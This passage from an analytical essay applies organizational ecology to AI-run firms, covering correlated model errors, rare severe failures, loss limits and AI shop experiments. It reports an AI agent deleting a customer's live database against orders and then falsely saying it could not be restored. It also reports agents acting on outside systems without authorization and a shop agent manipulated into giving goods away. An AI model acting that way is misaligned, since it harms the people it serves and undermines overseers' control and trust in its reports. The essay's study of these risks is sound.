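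Knight's router contained no language model, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the mistake. But the risk grows with the number of copies. If a technician has a 1% chance of missing any one server, the chance of missing at least one is about 8% with eight servers and 87% with 200. Software that installs the files and verifies every copy greatly reduces this risk, if the firm uses it for prompts, permissions and memories as well as program code.

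A similar fault has since affected a language model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different use. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had not captured the decline users were reporting. Knight's error was obvious within minutes because the firm was losing money. A slightly worse answer is much harder to notice, so an incomplete copy of an AI routine might stay in use for weeks.

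### Does reproducibility still bring inertia?

According to Assumption 3, a reproducible structure is hard to change. In human organizations, this is because members are attached to the structure and fear reopening old conflicts, but neither reason applies to a system prompt. A manager needs only a minute to shorten the refund period from 60 days to 30, and every copy can apply the new limit to its next case. The old version stays on file in case the change was a mistake.

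Hannan and colleagues' later theory, in which one change sets off a cascade of others, also supports this view. The damage depends partly on viscosity, meaning how slowly units comply with a change. If AI units comply with a new rule in minutes, they should miss far fewer opportunities while reorganizing. Intel's factories suggest that even people can combine exact copying with frequent change, since engineers could propose improvements as long as every site adopted them together. Each change had to go through a formal procedure. Fong follows one proposal through this procedure in *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*.

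The counterargument is that writing a new instruction is only a small part of changing a routine, because someone also has to establish that the new version works. Suppose a lender wants to be 95% confident that its agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000. If p is the chance of a serious mistake in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, this falls to 5% when n ≈ 3,000, so the agent has to handle about 3,000 test cases without a serious mistake. At five minutes per case, a reviewer needs 250 hours to check them, or more than six working weeks. The lender may have to repeat this after a one-minute edit, because nobody can tell from a model's weights what else the edit will affect.

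A firm can automate much of this testing where a program can recognize the right answer. It can also try the new version on 1% of its customers and withdraw it if complaints increase. Inertia also depends on how fast the environment changes, so a lender that needs six weeks to change its agent isn't inert if the rules on lending change once a year. Retesting therefore causes serious inertia only where the work is hard to check or conditions change quickly.

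Integration is a second source of delay, because other programs, suppliers and employees come to depend on the form of an agent's output as well as its content, as the formatting marks in GPT-4's code illustrate. In Hannan and colleagues' terms, AI reduces viscosity but may increase intricacy by connecting units more closely. It may also increase opacity if agents make arrangements with each other that no manager has seen. A change that each unit could adopt in a minute might then start a cascade of other changes that nobody could predict.

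Regulators may also slow changes by requiring recertification, even if nobody at the firm feels any loyalty to the old software. Once the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act apply, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system will need a new compliance assessment, though the act exempts changes that the provider of a continuously learning system specified in advance. The SEC's response to Knight had a similar effect. Its market access rule already required brokers to review their controls regularly and their chief executives to certify them every year. In the settlement, which SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the rule, Knight paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to examine how it tested and installed new code.

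AI therefore weakens Assumption 3 but probably doesn't eliminate it. Copying a routine no longer has to make it rigid, but proving that it is reliable may, because each change makes some of the proof obsolete. An operation that writes product descriptions could rewrite its prompt every afternoon, but one that approves mortgages would have good reason to make changes rarely and in large batches. Hannan and Freeman's conclusion could then hold for the mortgage operation, though for a different reason than the one they gave.

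A firm that rents its model may be unable to keep its routine unchanged. When the supplier retires the model, the firm has to retest the routine, repair its connections with other systems and perhaps obtain approval again, on a schedule it didn't choose. Hannan and colleagues' theory predicts that reorganizing makes a firm more likely to die, and a forced change disrupts the firm's work just as a voluntary one does.

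## Do copies of the same model fail together?

Copying a model can change how many mistakes happen at once, even though it doesn't change the average error rate. Suppose 1,000 firms each make one decision a day, with a 1% chance of error. On average, ten decisions a day are wrong. If the errors are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 3, so nearly every day has between one and 20 errors. If all the firms use one system and its errors are fully shared, all 1,000 decisions are wrong on about 1% of days and none are wrong on the rest. The average is still ten, but the standard deviation is about 100.

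Most real cases lie between these extremes. If n is the number of decisions, p the chance of error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two decisions, then

variance = n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

| Correlation between errors | Average errors per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, yet it would be very hard to notice, because an error at one firm raises the chance of an error at another only from 1% to 2%.

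Firms that use the same model don't necessarily share all its errors. If they handle different cases, their copies fail together only when the cases have something in common, such as a new type of fraud, or when an outage or a supplier's update affects every copy. If they handle the same case, whether their copies fail together depends on how consistent the model is. The steady agent described earlier always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, so all its copies would fail on those tasks, while copies of the erratic agent, with a 90% chance of success on every task, would fail independently. Consistency therefore makes an agent easier to manage inside one firm but makes its failures more correlated across firms.

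In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature of a small open model from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes its output more random. The correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71% to 69%.

### Alike at any moment, unsteady over time

Using copies of the same model should improve cross-sectional reliability, meaning that producers differ less from each other. A customer who sent one application to 50 insurers using the same model and instructions would probably get much more similar quotes than from 50 human underwriters. Temporal reliability, meaning consistency from one occasion to the next, is a separate matter.

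Suppose 100 payroll bureaus each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about one bureau fails on a typical day. If they share a fault, all 100 fail together on three or four days a year. A client who looks only at its own bureau sees no difference, because that bureau fails equally often in both cases. But when the fault is shared, the industry's total output varies much more, and a client whose bureau fails can't get another one to pay its staff that day.

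### Why competitors choose the same algorithm

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry comes from agriculture, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

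In their model, two firms each hire one candidate. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or one from a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Recruiters at different firms make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

For example, suppose only one of three applicants is good. A recruiter ranks that applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

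| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Firm uses a recruiter | 40.5% | 44% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both had kept their recruiters. The firm that hires second gets the second choice from a ranking that may already have led its rival to a poor hire, whereas its own recruiter would have judged the candidates independently.

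Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids the problem. In the example, an algorithm that ranked the good applicant first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10% would beat the recruiters even if both firms used it.

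The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a related hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that a single system could combine many different algorithms and so keep the benefit of several assessments, though they are unsure whether this is practical. The loss also depends on firms competing for the same candidates. Payroll bureaus don't take turns choosing from a list, so they don't have this reason to want independent errors.

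But the example illustrates how selection can spread a shared system. A firm that adopts the algorithm gains an advantage over a rival that hasn't, even if the two firms together end up worse off.

### Correlated errors between different models

Firms could try to avoid shared failures by using models from different suppliers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

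| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure. If the trend holds, suppliers that compete on accuracy may also make their models fail in more similar ways.

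Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% of applicants got none, though some may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, firms made the best hires when they used the newest models from different companies. Among the groups using language models, firms that all used the same one made the worst hires. The newest models were more correlated with each other than randomly selected models were, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

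A weakness of the leaderboard comparison is that even models that make independent errors would not choose wrong answers at random, because some questions are harder and some wrong answers are more tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed data from the same leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each language model's ability and each answer choice's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face, some excess agreement remained, and it seemed to depend on who had built the models.

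However, this method estimates which questions are difficult from the models' mistakes. If every model gets a question wrong because of the same blind spot, the method will classify the question as difficult. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, although these models probably share much of their training. They conclude that we can't tell from the Helm data whether its models form a monoculture.

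This dispute matters less to a firm than to a researcher, because if every model misreads the same difficult contract clause, the failures happen together whatever the cause. It matters more when comparing AI-run with human-run operations, because a clause that confuses every model might also confuse most lawyers. Replacing the lawyers with models would then add little correlation between failures.

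Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, to judge which of two responses was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across six leading models, adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the average correlation on this test. This only partly answers Jo and colleagues' objection, because Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the mistakes of smaller models, which may struggle with different questions.

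Two other studies found similar patterns in forecasting and law. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These studies use different measures, so their numbers don't show whether correlation is rising. They also test answers to questions, whereas agents running a business might share fewer failures because their instructions, tools and memories differ.

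### One model checking another

A firm that uses one model to check another gets less protection if both make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues express this as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

| Judges or forecasters | Correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
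| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Ten copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |

Adding copies hardly helps. Begin and colleagues found that the effective number stayed at about 1.4 with anywhere from five to 40 copies.

Suppose two models each make an error 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong about 60% of the time, so it catches only about 40% of the first model's errors. With a checker that catches 40% of errors and unlimited retries, the 20-step process described earlier would succeed only about 54% of the time, compared with 36% without checks.

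A model's most confident errors may be the hardest for another model to catch. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated 96% of another system's most confident errors in one set of tests, compared with about 50% expected from their general tendencies. A firm that reviews only low-confidence answers would never send these errors to the checker.

Voting among models has the same weakness. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right.

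A firm can choose checkers that are less alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by the statistical patterns in their text. The least similar pairs had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Using different formats can also help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found that when models translated programming tasks into formal specifications, using two different formal languages reduced matching errors from 25% to 22% on one benchmark and from 10% to 6% on another.

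Diversity can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. But the three models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves. A firm can avoid this trade-off where an ordinary program can check the work, as with refunds.

### Selection when competitors fail together

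Clients can punish an unreliable firm by switching to a better one, but this works poorly if every competitor makes the same mistake. Suppose ten insurers use the same model, and it wrongly rejects a certain kind of flood claim. Customers who switch insurers will find that the new one rejects such claims too. All ten firms may lose money, but none does worse than the others, so selection within the industry is weak. Each firm can also defend its rejections as standard industry practice, which may be enough for accountability in Hannan and Freeman's sense.

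Shared failures can still threaten the whole group. A similar problem arises in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, where a population whose members all behave identically can persist if each faces separate risks, but risks extinction if one event affects them all. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, show that when individuals' risks are correlated, selection can appear to act on groups. In business, the group would be all the firms that depend on one model. After a shared failure, human-run rivals could take these firms' customers, or a regulator could restrict all the firms at once, as it might if all of a city's driverless taxis stopped together.

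According to *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, another biological paper, how much a group suffers from such swings depends on how common it is. For example, suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the sales of AI-run firms rise by 50% in a good year and fall by 50% in a bad one, while those of human-run firms stay the same. If AI-run firms start with 1% of the market, they have about 1.5% after a good year and 0.5% after a bad one, so their expected share hardly changes. If they start with 50%, they have 60% after a good year and 33% after a bad one, so their expected share falls to about 47%.

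A type of organization whose firms all fail at once could therefore spread easily while rare and meet stronger selection only after it is common. By then, few human-run firms may be left to take its customers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* describes a milder version of this risk in forecasting. The human forecasting community it studied was still considerably more accurate than the best language model, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161, but that advantage could shrink if the forecasters came to rely on AI.

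### Repairing a shared fault

The main argument for shared systems is that someone can find a fault once and repair it everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan make the related point that if every firm hires with one algorithm, discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate, because outcomes depend directly on a single ranking.

Shared systems also make rare faults easier to find. Suppose a fault affects one case in 10,000, and a firm handles 1,000 cases a month. The firm will see the fault about once every ten months and may dismiss it as bad luck. If 1,000 such firms use the same model, the fault will appear about 100 times a month. If they report these cases to the supplier, the supplier can see the pattern and correct the fault for all of them. If each firm had its own system with its own fault, the firms would need 1,000 separate investigations.

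This depends on firms reporting their failures, which they may prefer to hide from clients and regulators. A firm gains little competitive advantage by finding a fault if the supplier then repairs it for everyone, so selection gives firms only a weak incentive to look. A repair sent to every firm at once can also cause a shared failure, unless the supplier tries it on a few customers first.

Repair works best for faults that show up often and do little damage each time, because the supplier can learn from the early cases before many more occur. It protects much less against a fault that stays hidden until one unusual day and then affects every firm at once.

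## How should rare but severe AI errors be counted?

A severe error is one that does far more harm than the task is worth, however rarely it happens. Until the first one occurs, a system capable of such an error can have the same record as a system that isn't, so anyone choosing between them may have to judge the risk without any examples. This is especially hard with language models because they sometimes fail at things that people find easy.

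### Jagged capability

Managers often decide what to delegate by how difficult the work seems. If a new analyst can value a company, her boss will assume she can also read a table correctly. The same assumption is unsafe for language models because their capability is jagged, meaning that they succeed at some hard tasks but fail at some that people find easy.

The idea became widely known through a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The quality of their work improved by 40%, according to an online summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua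 et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

The researchers chose another task, a business case, because GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes. According to the summary, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the experiment tested people using a model, not a model working alone. But the consultants were experts who could have ignored GPT-4's answer, and having it still made them less accurate. A person who approves an AI system's work may therefore let through an error that he would not have made himself.

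The Remote Labor Index, a more recent benchmark, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to a professional's. When the benchmark was released, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The best score has risen from six projects to 38 in less than a year, although the newer models also had better supporting software and larger budgets.

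The models' success is still uneven. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that they do no worse on projects that took professionals longer. In minutes, they can finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. METR's time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, so they fit this work poorly.

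These results don't show whether the unevenness is shrinking, because the index measures the share of projects that succeed, not how predictable the failures are. They do show that average performance can improve greatly while how hard a project is for humans remains a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also caution that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

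*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) identifies one possible cause of jaggedness in a neural network trained on a small artificial task. To predict the next in a series of boards, the network had to calculate a sum from the current board and combine it with information from earlier ones. It learned to calculate the sum only patchily, and the gaps explained some of its wrong predictions. If language models learn in a similar way, a bookkeeping agent with an incomplete grasp of sales tax could process thousands of invoices correctly, then fail on the first one that required the part it had not learned.

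### Averages and hidden failures

An average error rate can mislead because errors differ in cost. Suppose one agent makes a $10 mistake on 2% of its tasks. Another makes a $10 mistake on 0.1% of its tasks, but also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of making a $2 million error. The second agent makes fewer errors, but they cost about $200 per task on average, compared with 20 cents for the first. In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend recording how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how much harm the violation does, as nuclear engineers do when they assess risk.

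Even if all errors are equally severe, a benchmark may understate how many of them users will encounter. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats a model as having the right answers at scattered points and estimating answers in the gaps. He compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between two and eight meters, with the longer spans less safe. The average span is five meters, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average length of the span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters.

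In Gans's main model, the points lie at random, and the gap around a typical user's question is twice as long as the average gap. Doubling the number of points halves the gaps but leaves their relative lengths unchanged. On the bridge, the spans would shrink to one and four meters, and the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the longer ones. Gans uses this pattern to explain how benchmark scores can rise while surprising failures continue.

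This theory doesn't measure how uneven any real model is. The bias arises only if a test gives short and long gaps equal weight. A firm that tested an agent on a random sample of its own past cases would encounter the gaps as often as its customers do. But past cases don't include situations that haven't arisen yet, and a sample of a few hundred would probably miss the rarest situations that have.

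The firm also has to recognize errors. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. When the judge assessed newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges accepted 6.3%. Human judges therefore rejected at least 65% of the work it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a bathroom that it delivered, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Someone had to open the 3D file to discover this.

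Most failures on the index would not count as severe, because a client would notice them before any harm was done. Among the earlier agents' failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. A client who receives a truncated video, for example, loses some time. Errors matter most here when they look like finished work or take effect before anyone checks.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

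If each task carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe error and a firm performs 1,000 tasks a year, then

chance of an error-free year = (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 90%

If a firm's severe errors occur at random, on average once every ten years, it has about a 37% chance of going ten years without one, and half of all such firms would operate for nearly seven years or longer before their first. We should therefore expect a clean record of several years whether or not a firm carries this risk.

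The calculation for the lender's test cases applies generally. After a large number n of independent tasks without a severe error, we can say with 95% confidence that the severe error rate is at most about 3/n.

| Tasks without a severe error | Highest rate not excluded | Time needed at 1,000 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 10 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 years |
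| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300 years |

If a single severe error occurs, the firm would need about 47,000 tasks instead of 30,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the supplier replaces the model every year, the firm may never collect enough evidence about any one version.

If 1,000 firms using the same model each performed 1,000 tasks a year and pooled their records, they would reach 30,000 tasks in 11 days. But the rule assumes that the tasks are independent. For a fault that appears only on unusual days, such as the day of a market crash, the number of days matters more than the number of tasks. Eleven days without a failure exclude only faults triggered by conditions that occur on more than about one day in four, however many tasks the firms complete.

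### Why selection may favor the hidden risk

Suppose a firm saves $50 per task by letting an agent act without approval, and the agent has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a $2 million error. Over 1,000 tasks a year, the firm saves $50,000 but loses an average of $200,000 to errors, so it would do better on average to keep human approval.

Its record will usually suggest the opposite. About 74% of such firms have no severe error in their first three years, and during that time they are more profitable than cautious rivals. Their results also look steady, because errors that haven't happened yet don't add to the variance clients and investors can measure. People who want reliability but judge it by recent results may therefore give their money to the less reliable firm. Competitors may also copy a bad routine during its several good years, which is the reverse of the case *Myopia of Selection*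 described, where a good routine has a bad year.

The owners may not want to correct the mistake even if they understand the risk. If the firm is worth $300,000, its owners can lose only that much when a $2 million error bankrupts it, and clients and creditors bear the rest. The owners' expected loss is then about $29,000 a year, less than the $50,000 they save, so they profit from taking the risk unless an insurer or a regulator makes them pay for it.

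Selection eventually removes many of these firms. But if new ones with the same risk keep entering, the industry can always contain many that have not yet failed.

### Severe failures by agents and by people

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells software for building applications, deleted a live database belonging to a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, while he had forbidden any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

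This happened to a customer using a commercial product, though he was trying it out on a new project. In the best-known incidents of 2026, by contrast, agents that AI laboratories were testing or training acted on outside organizations' systems without authorization. Laboratories sometimes give agents unusual goals or remove safeguards during tests, so the rate of such behavior there can't be applied to an agent that handles refunds. The incidents do show that agents can harm people outside the organization that runs them. This matters for selection because clients and investors punish failures that hurt them, while outsiders have no business to withdraw and must rely on courts, regulators or publicity.

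People cause similar failures. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which stores program code for other companies, deleted the company's live database by mistake. Several backup methods had failed unnoticed, and customers lost about six hours of changes. In 2020, Citibank accidentally sent nearly $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon after three people approved the payment.

None of these cases gives a rate, because news reports cover the failures and not how often an agent or an employee did the same work safely. Surgery is one of the few fields with usable figures for human error. *Incidence, Patterns, and Prevention of Wrong-Site Surgery* (Kwaan, Studdert and colleagues, 2006) found that surgeons operated on the wrong part of the body in about one of every 113,000 non-spine operations. The data came from a malpractice insurer, so they may not include unreported cases. Cima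 and colleagues (2008) found that surgical teams at the Mayo Clinic left an object inside about one patient in 5,500.

A hospital would need about 339,000 cases without a comparable error to show that an AI-run operation was at least as safe as the surgeons in the first study. Matching the second figure would take 16,500. The human standard varies widely with the type of error, so a firm comparing AI with people has to compare the same error in the same work.

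Rabanser and colleagues suggest a reporting system for agents modeled on aviation's, in which pilots and others report incidents anonymously. Reports of near misses would make the rate of disasters easier to estimate, because near misses are more common. Suppose agents attempted to delete live data once in 1,000 tasks and a safeguard stopped 90% of the attempts, so that 1 in 10,000 tasks ended in disaster. A firm could estimate the rate of attempts and the fraction stopped from far fewer tasks than it would need to estimate the disaster rate directly.

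### People who watch for the unforeseen

A firm can also employ people to look for failures that nobody has recorded yet. Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen (2019), in *High Reliability in Digital Organizing*, studied how F-Secure, a Finnish computer security company, did this. Its software protected customers against malware and acted alone, because it dealt with more than a million threats on a typical day, too many for people to approve each decision.

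The software followed rules, which exposed it to what computer scientists call the frame problem: a program can't respond competently to a situation that its rules don't cover. Criminals exploit this by designing malware that changes its form. The software can't report the threats it fails to recognize, so someone else has to find them. Salovaara and colleagues describe three layers of work at F-Secure:

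- **Core.** Software detects and blocks malware automatically. A second detection program, made by another company, provides an independent verdict.
- **Improvement.** Analysts study customers' complaints and unusual patterns in the logs, then correct the rules. Customers' computers download new rules several times a day.
- **Anticipation.** Other analysts search for threats that F-Secure has never met. They set up vulnerable servers to attract attacks, follow discussions among security researchers and exchange samples with competitors.

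The last group exists partly because people also become fixed in their views. An analyst who spends every shift repairing known faults may stop imagining new ones.

When the front-line team can't solve a problem within an hour or two, it passes it to people with more time and expertise. Meanwhile, analysts can protect customers by blocking a single harmful file until a more general rule is written. After a serious case, the analysts must investigate the cause and record what should change. One analyst said the front-line team didn't need to learn from such a case, because the corrected software would prevent it from recurring.

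Corrections can do damage too. A bad rule could block a site such as Google for every customer at once, and one faulty rule caused false alarms for 70 to 80 users. F-Secure therefore tested new rules before release and ran some in a mode that only reported what they would have blocked. Such tests can miss faults. In 2024, a faulty update from another security company, CrowdStrike, passed an automated check that contained a bug and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

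The study rests on 15 interviews and two half-days of observation at one successful company. It shows how F-Secure organized its work, but it can't establish how many severe errors this prevented, and it didn't compare F-Secure with a company that lacked the third layer. It also concerned rule-based software. A language model has no fixed list of situations and will usually respond even to a situation its designers never imagined. This makes it more flexible than F-Secure's rules, but a person may still have to notice that the response is wrong.

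F-Secure nevertheless shows that an operation can depend on human judgment even when software makes every routine decision and people don't approve individual cases. The human work is expensive, though, and its benefits are largely invisible until a new threat arrives. A competitor that dismissed everyone in the anticipation layer would have lower costs and, for a while, the same results.

### Limits on loss

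The strict requirements in the table apply to the probability of an error. A firm may find it much easier to limit the damage an error can do. It can deny an agent access to live databases, cap the amount it can spend, or allow it only reversible actions. Replit took this kind of measure when it separated test data from live data.

A limit also reduces how much evidence the firm needs. Let L be the largest possible loss from one error and s the saving per task. After n tasks without a severe error, the expected loss per task could still be as high as 3L/n. The saving exceeds this only if

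n > 3L/s

With a possible loss of $2 million and a saving of $50 per task, the firm needs 120,000 error-free tasks, which would take 120 years at 1,000 tasks a year. If it limits the loss to $10,000, it needs only 600, which take about seven months. The limit lets the firm tolerate more uncertainty about the agent's accuracy, but doesn't make the agent more accurate.

Setting reliability requirements by the consequences of failure is a strong reply to the argument that autonomous operation must wait for near-perfect agents. Rabanser and colleagues expect high-stakes autonomous work to need at least 99.9% accuracy, but even they cite IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that permits different failure rates depending on the consequences. By that logic, an agent that can lose at most $100 on a task needs far less evidence of reliability than one that can empty a bank account.

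The limit has to apply to the total loss, because software can repeat an error quickly. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through 4 million trades, so a cap on the size of each trade would have done little to help. Suppose a retailer lets its agent pay refunds of up to $500 each and a total of $10,000 a day. A fault that makes the agent approve false claims can cost no more than $10,000 a day, but the loss could reach $300,000 if nobody notices for a month. The retailer needs a person or another program to check the payments often enough to keep the total loss within its budget.

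Reversing an action also depends on noticing the error in time, and sometimes on other people's cooperation. Some of Revlon's lenders refused to return about $500 million of Citibank's money, and the bank needed two years and an appeal to win the right to recover it. Rabanser and colleagues consider the ability to undo actions especially important when no person checks those actions first.

Limits can also delay legitimate refunds. After a product recall, the retailer might owe $50,000 in refunds in one day. The agent would stop at $10,000 and the remaining customers would wait for an employee, so service would be slower on days of unusual demand. In Hannan and Freeman's terms, this is more variation in timeliness, but most retailers would probably accept it in return for less risk of a very large loss.

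Some AI errors can cause harm with no useful upper limit. A firm can't recall confidential records once strangers have copied them, and a medical advice line can't limit the harm from telling a patient with a heart attack to rest at home. If such an error would cost $5 million and each automated call saved $50, the line would need to automate 300,000 calls without such an error before the saving clearly outweighed the risk. Until then, it could let the AI agent handle calls about appointments and opening hours while a nurse took every call about symptoms, provided the agent could reliably tell the two kinds of call apart.

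## What happened when AI systems ran whole operations?

An agent that runs a business has to spend months ordering stock, setting prices, answering customers and keeping its promises to them, and a mistake in one task can disrupt the others. Since 2025, several companies, a journalist and a professor have let AI agents try this, and most of the businesses lost money or earned nothing. Driverless taxis do a narrower job but have a much longer record. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by late 2025.

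### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs is a startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop and posed as the wholesaler.

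The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic had given the agent a customer database, a web browser, a record of what each item cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering.

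One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. In the first phase, it had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic says it had rediscovered that bureaucracy matters because checklists preserve what an organization has learned. Hannan and Freeman expected clients to accept this kind of trade, with higher prices and longer waits in return for a promise they could rely on.

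A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it denied only about one in nine requests for lenient treatment of customers. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents sharing an underlying model and therefore the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed and sold custom merchandise, did better, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

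The improvement can't all be attributed to the procedure, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and its employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts. The agent did worse with less friendly customers. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom persuaded it to give away snacks and even a PlayStation 5. The second phase was also not fully autonomous, because a person still had to approve purchases and staff often had to step in when the agents got into trouble with customers.

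### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

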